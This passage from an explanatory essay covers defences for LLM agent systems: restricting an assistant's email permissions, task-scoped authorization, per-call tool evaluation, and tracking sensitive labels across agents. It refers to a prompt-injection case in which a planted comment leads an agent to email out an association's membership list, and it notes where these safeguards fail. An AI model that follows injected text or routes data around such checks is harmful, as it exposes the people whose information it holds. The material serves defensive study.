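The association could protect its membership list without improving the detector. It could restrict the assistant's email account so that it can write only to members and can't attach files. It could tie authorization to the task, so that the secretary's request allows one newsletter and nothing else. It could also isolate the research agent, which reads web pages, from the list and keep the text that agent returns labelled as outside material. Either of the first two measures would stop the second email even if the comment fooled every model in the chain.

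Restrictions on an agent have to closely match the harm they are meant to prevent. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. If the agent may send web requests, it can send out a customer database without leaving the sandbox. Yang's software therefore evaluates each tool call before it runs and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". If the evaluation fails, the software returns "review" instead of allowing the call. On Yang's own 300 test cases, it gave the right verdict 95% of the time. That is useful, but it still leaves errors that a fixed permission wouldn't make.

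Steps that are each allowed can also combine to cause harm, for example when one agent retrieves private information, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. *SafeFlow* (2026) proposes labelling sensitive content, keeping the labels attached as agents rewrite it, and checking them before anything leaves the system.

All these measures have drawbacks. Ghosh and colleagues note that sandboxes need extra computation and don't suit every tool, that strict rules on the form of tool calls can block legitimate new uses, and that human approval depends on someone being available. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. Someone also has to keep the permissions up to date. If the secretary wants to send the newsletter to a guest speaker, the assistant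 will refuse until she changes the list of allowed recipients.

Permissions prevent much less harm when the text itself is harmful. The newsletter with the councillor's address goes to its intended readers, through a permitted tool, for a task the secretary requested. Suppose a detector misses 100 harmful passages, of which 60 would lead to a forbidden action and 40 would cause harm by being read. A perfect permission system would block all 60 actions but still let the other 40 passages through. The association could limit the damage by having the secretary read each draft or by running a detector on the finished newsletter, but these checks work only if the secretary or the detector recognizes the harm. Yang's software does not cover general content moderation.

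NVIDIA's research assistant shows the same limit. Its tools could only search and read, so an attacker had little chance of making it delete a file or send a message. But the assistant still wrote harmful reports for 24% of the harmful requests before Ghosh and colleagues added the prompt rules and the detector.
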